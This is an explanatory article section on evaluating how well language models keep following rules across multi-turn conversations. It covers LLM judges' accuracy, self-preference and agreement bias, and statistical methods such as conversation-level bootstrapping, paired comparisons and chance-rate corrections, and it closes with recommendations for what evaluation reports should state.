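*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations about scientific papers, medical research or company reports. In each pair, one conversation had one flaw planted in one turn. One type of flaw, a failure of persistence, was breaking an instruction the user had given early on. To get credit, a judge had to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

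The researchers turned the results into chess-style ratings for both the judges and the pairs. If judge j has strength s_j and pair q has difficulty d_q, the probability that the judge gets the pair right is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{s_j}{s_j + d_q}$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 1959, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 1867. GPT-oss-20B scored lowest at 762. With a 92-point lead, Gemini would succeed about 63% of the time on a pair that GPT-5.5 would get right half the time.

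GPT-5.5's high rank as a judge should be treated with caution, because it also wrote and checked the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a model's preference for its own text. Part of GPT-5.5's advantage might also come from its role as checker, since it helped remove pairs that didn't match its own assessment. Both explanations are reasons not to use a model as a judge on a test it wrote.

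Weak judges also gave the wrong reasons, blaming evasive answers too often. In the worst case, the share they blamed on evasiveness was 41.6 percentage points above the true share. A developer who relied on such a judge might try to fix evasiveness when the real problem was a forgotten instruction.

The judges also rated each conversation separately from 1 to 10. Their ranking on this task had a correlation of 0.81 with their ranking on comparing pairs. Skill at choosing the better of two conversations is therefore related to skill at rating one alone, but not identical to it.

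The test conversations were all machine-generated. People checked 120 of the pairs and found 17 that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. The final benchmark leaves out those 17 and the hardest 5% of the rest, where such mistakes were most common.

### When several judges agree on the wrong verdict

A common safeguard is to have several models judge each item and take the majority verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, October 2026) examined panels of 5 to 17 judges on five benchmarks and found that the majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of items.

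The highest rate, 37%, came from a test of whether judges can pick the reply that follows an instruction. The 34% on Chatbot Arena, a collection of user votes, is less worrying than it looks because people often disagree about which answer is better. None of the five tests measures whether a model keeps following rules over a long conversation.

Agreement among judges didn't guarantee a correct verdict. On one Chatbot Arena item, every judge chose the same answer, but the person had chosen the other. The verdict on that item was also very unstable when the researchers changed the order of the answers. Earlier studies had found that judges often favour an answer because of its position, and swapping the order is an easy way to check for this bias.

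Ba and colleagues combined several such warning signs into a risk score that needs no human labels. On average, the majority was wrong on 27% of all items but on only 15% of the half with the lowest risk scores. The best existing method reached 17%, so the improvement is modest. A score like this can help researchers decide which verdicts people should check, but it can't replace those checks.

Peng and colleagues found that three leading judges shared 16% of their errors on research reports. If the judges' errors were independent, the overlap would be about 4%, assuming overlap means the errors two judges share as a percentage of all errors made by either. A panel of different judges can therefore correct some of its members' mistakes, but fewer than if their errors were independent.

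Asking the same judge several times helps less. In Peng and colleagues' tests, most of the improvement came within three to five votes. Repetition averages out random variation, but not a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### From single replies to whole conversations

The same results can sound reassuring or alarming, depending on how researchers add them up. If a model complies on 95% of turns and its failures are independent, the share of ten-turn conversations without a breach is

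$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Failures are rarely independent, so the per-turn score isn't enough to work out how many conversations have no breach. Suppose a model passes 95% of turns in a set of ten-turn conversations. If it fails on every turn of one conversation in 20 and never in the others, 95% of conversations have no breach. If no conversation has more than one failure, only 50% have none. A report therefore needs the conversation-level figure as well.

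CompliBench offers a real example, though the figures are for judges' accuracy rather than compliance. If GPT-5's errors on health-care dialogues had been independent, it would have judged about 14% of whole dialogues correctly, but it judged 28.4% correctly. Differences in dialogue length could explain part of the gap, but GPT-5's errors probably also clustered in certain dialogues.

Judge errors also accumulate over a conversation. If a judge accepts 88.3% of compliant replies and its errors are independent, a ten-turn conversation in which every reply follows a single rule would pass every check only 29% of the time. A judge that is accurate enough for an average over turns may therefore be useless for deciding whether a whole conversation was free of breaches.

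Giving partial credit for some of the rules, or using loose instead of strict scoring on IFEval, also changes the result.

### Intervals, pairs, repeated runs and chance

Ten replies from one conversation are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because a model that breaks a rule at turn 4 may well break it again at turn 5. If the correlation between replies in the same conversation is r and each conversation has m replies, the effective number of replies is the actual number divided by

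$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

With 100 ten-turn conversations and a correlation of 0.3 between scores in the same conversation, the 1,000 replies give about as much information as 270 independent ones. Treating all 1,000 as independent makes the standard error about half as large as it should be.

Bootstrapping whole conversations avoids this problem. The researchers draw 100 conversations at random from their 100, allowing repeats and keeping each conversation's turns together, and recalculate the score. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling single replies instead would make the range too narrow. RankJudge's intervals similarly account for all the judges having scored the same pairs.

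Running two models on the same conversations makes comparisons more precise. Suppose model A completes 150 of 200 conversations without a breach and model B completes 140. If the results are treated as separate samples, the difference of five percentage points has a standard error of about 4.5 points. But if both models succeed on 136 of the conversations, A alone on 14 and B alone on 4, comparing them conversation by conversation reduces the standard error to about 2.1 points, which makes the evidence that A does better much stronger.

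Repeated runs show how much a model's results vary by chance, but they can't replace more conversations. Suppose half the variance in scores comes from differences between conversations and half from differences between runs of the same conversation. Running each conversation ten times instead of once reduces the variance of the average by 45%, while using twice as many conversations, each run once, reduces it by 50% with a fifth as many runs.

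Models can also satisfy a rule by chance, and SEQUOR's filter allowed this in up to 30% of ordinary replies. If g is the rate at which a model meets the rule without being told, and p is its rate with the rule, then the share of replies in which it really follows the rule is roughly

$$\frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

With a chance rate of 30%, a score of 65% means the model follows the rule about half the time. Researchers can measure the chance rate by running the same conversations without the rule. The same correction applies to relapse.

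Researchers can also correct for judge errors by solving Lee and colleagues' formula for θ:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Estimating the judge's error rates requires human labels. In one example, where the judge accepts 90% of good replies and 30% of bad ones, a 95% interval less than ten points wide requires about 200 labelled replies, even with unlimited test data.

A judge's error rates may also differ between the models it compares, a risk that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies. If the judge accepts 92% of one model's compliant replies and 85% of another's, the two models would appear about six points apart even if both comply 90% of the time. Researchers therefore need labelled replies from every model they compare, preferably including some from late turns.

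### What an evaluation report should state

A report should name the exact model, say whether it is base or fine-tuned, and give the full prompt and decoding settings. It should also say who wrote the user's messages, whether the history contained the model's own replies, and at which turns the rules changed.

An evaluation report should state what counted as success, whether replies could earn partial credit, and whether withdrawn rules counted. If a program scored the replies, the report should give the program's version and say what text it removed before scoring. If a model judged them, the report should give the model and prompt, what the model read, how many rules it checked at once, and how often it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected replies that people had labelled. A separate score for answer quality would reveal poor replies like "No. 0 1 2 3 4,".

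A useful result might look like this invented example: "In 200 ten-turn conversations, the model followed 84% of the rules in force (95% interval 80% to 88%, from resampling whole conversations), and it broke no rules in 45% of conversations. When the model wasn't given the rules, its replies still met them 12% of the time. On 300 replies labelled by people, the judge accepted 93% of the compliant replies and 4% of the violations."

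Researchers should also publish the replies themselves. Judges are improving quickly, and publishing the replies lets others rescore an old experiment without rerunning a model that may no longer be available.
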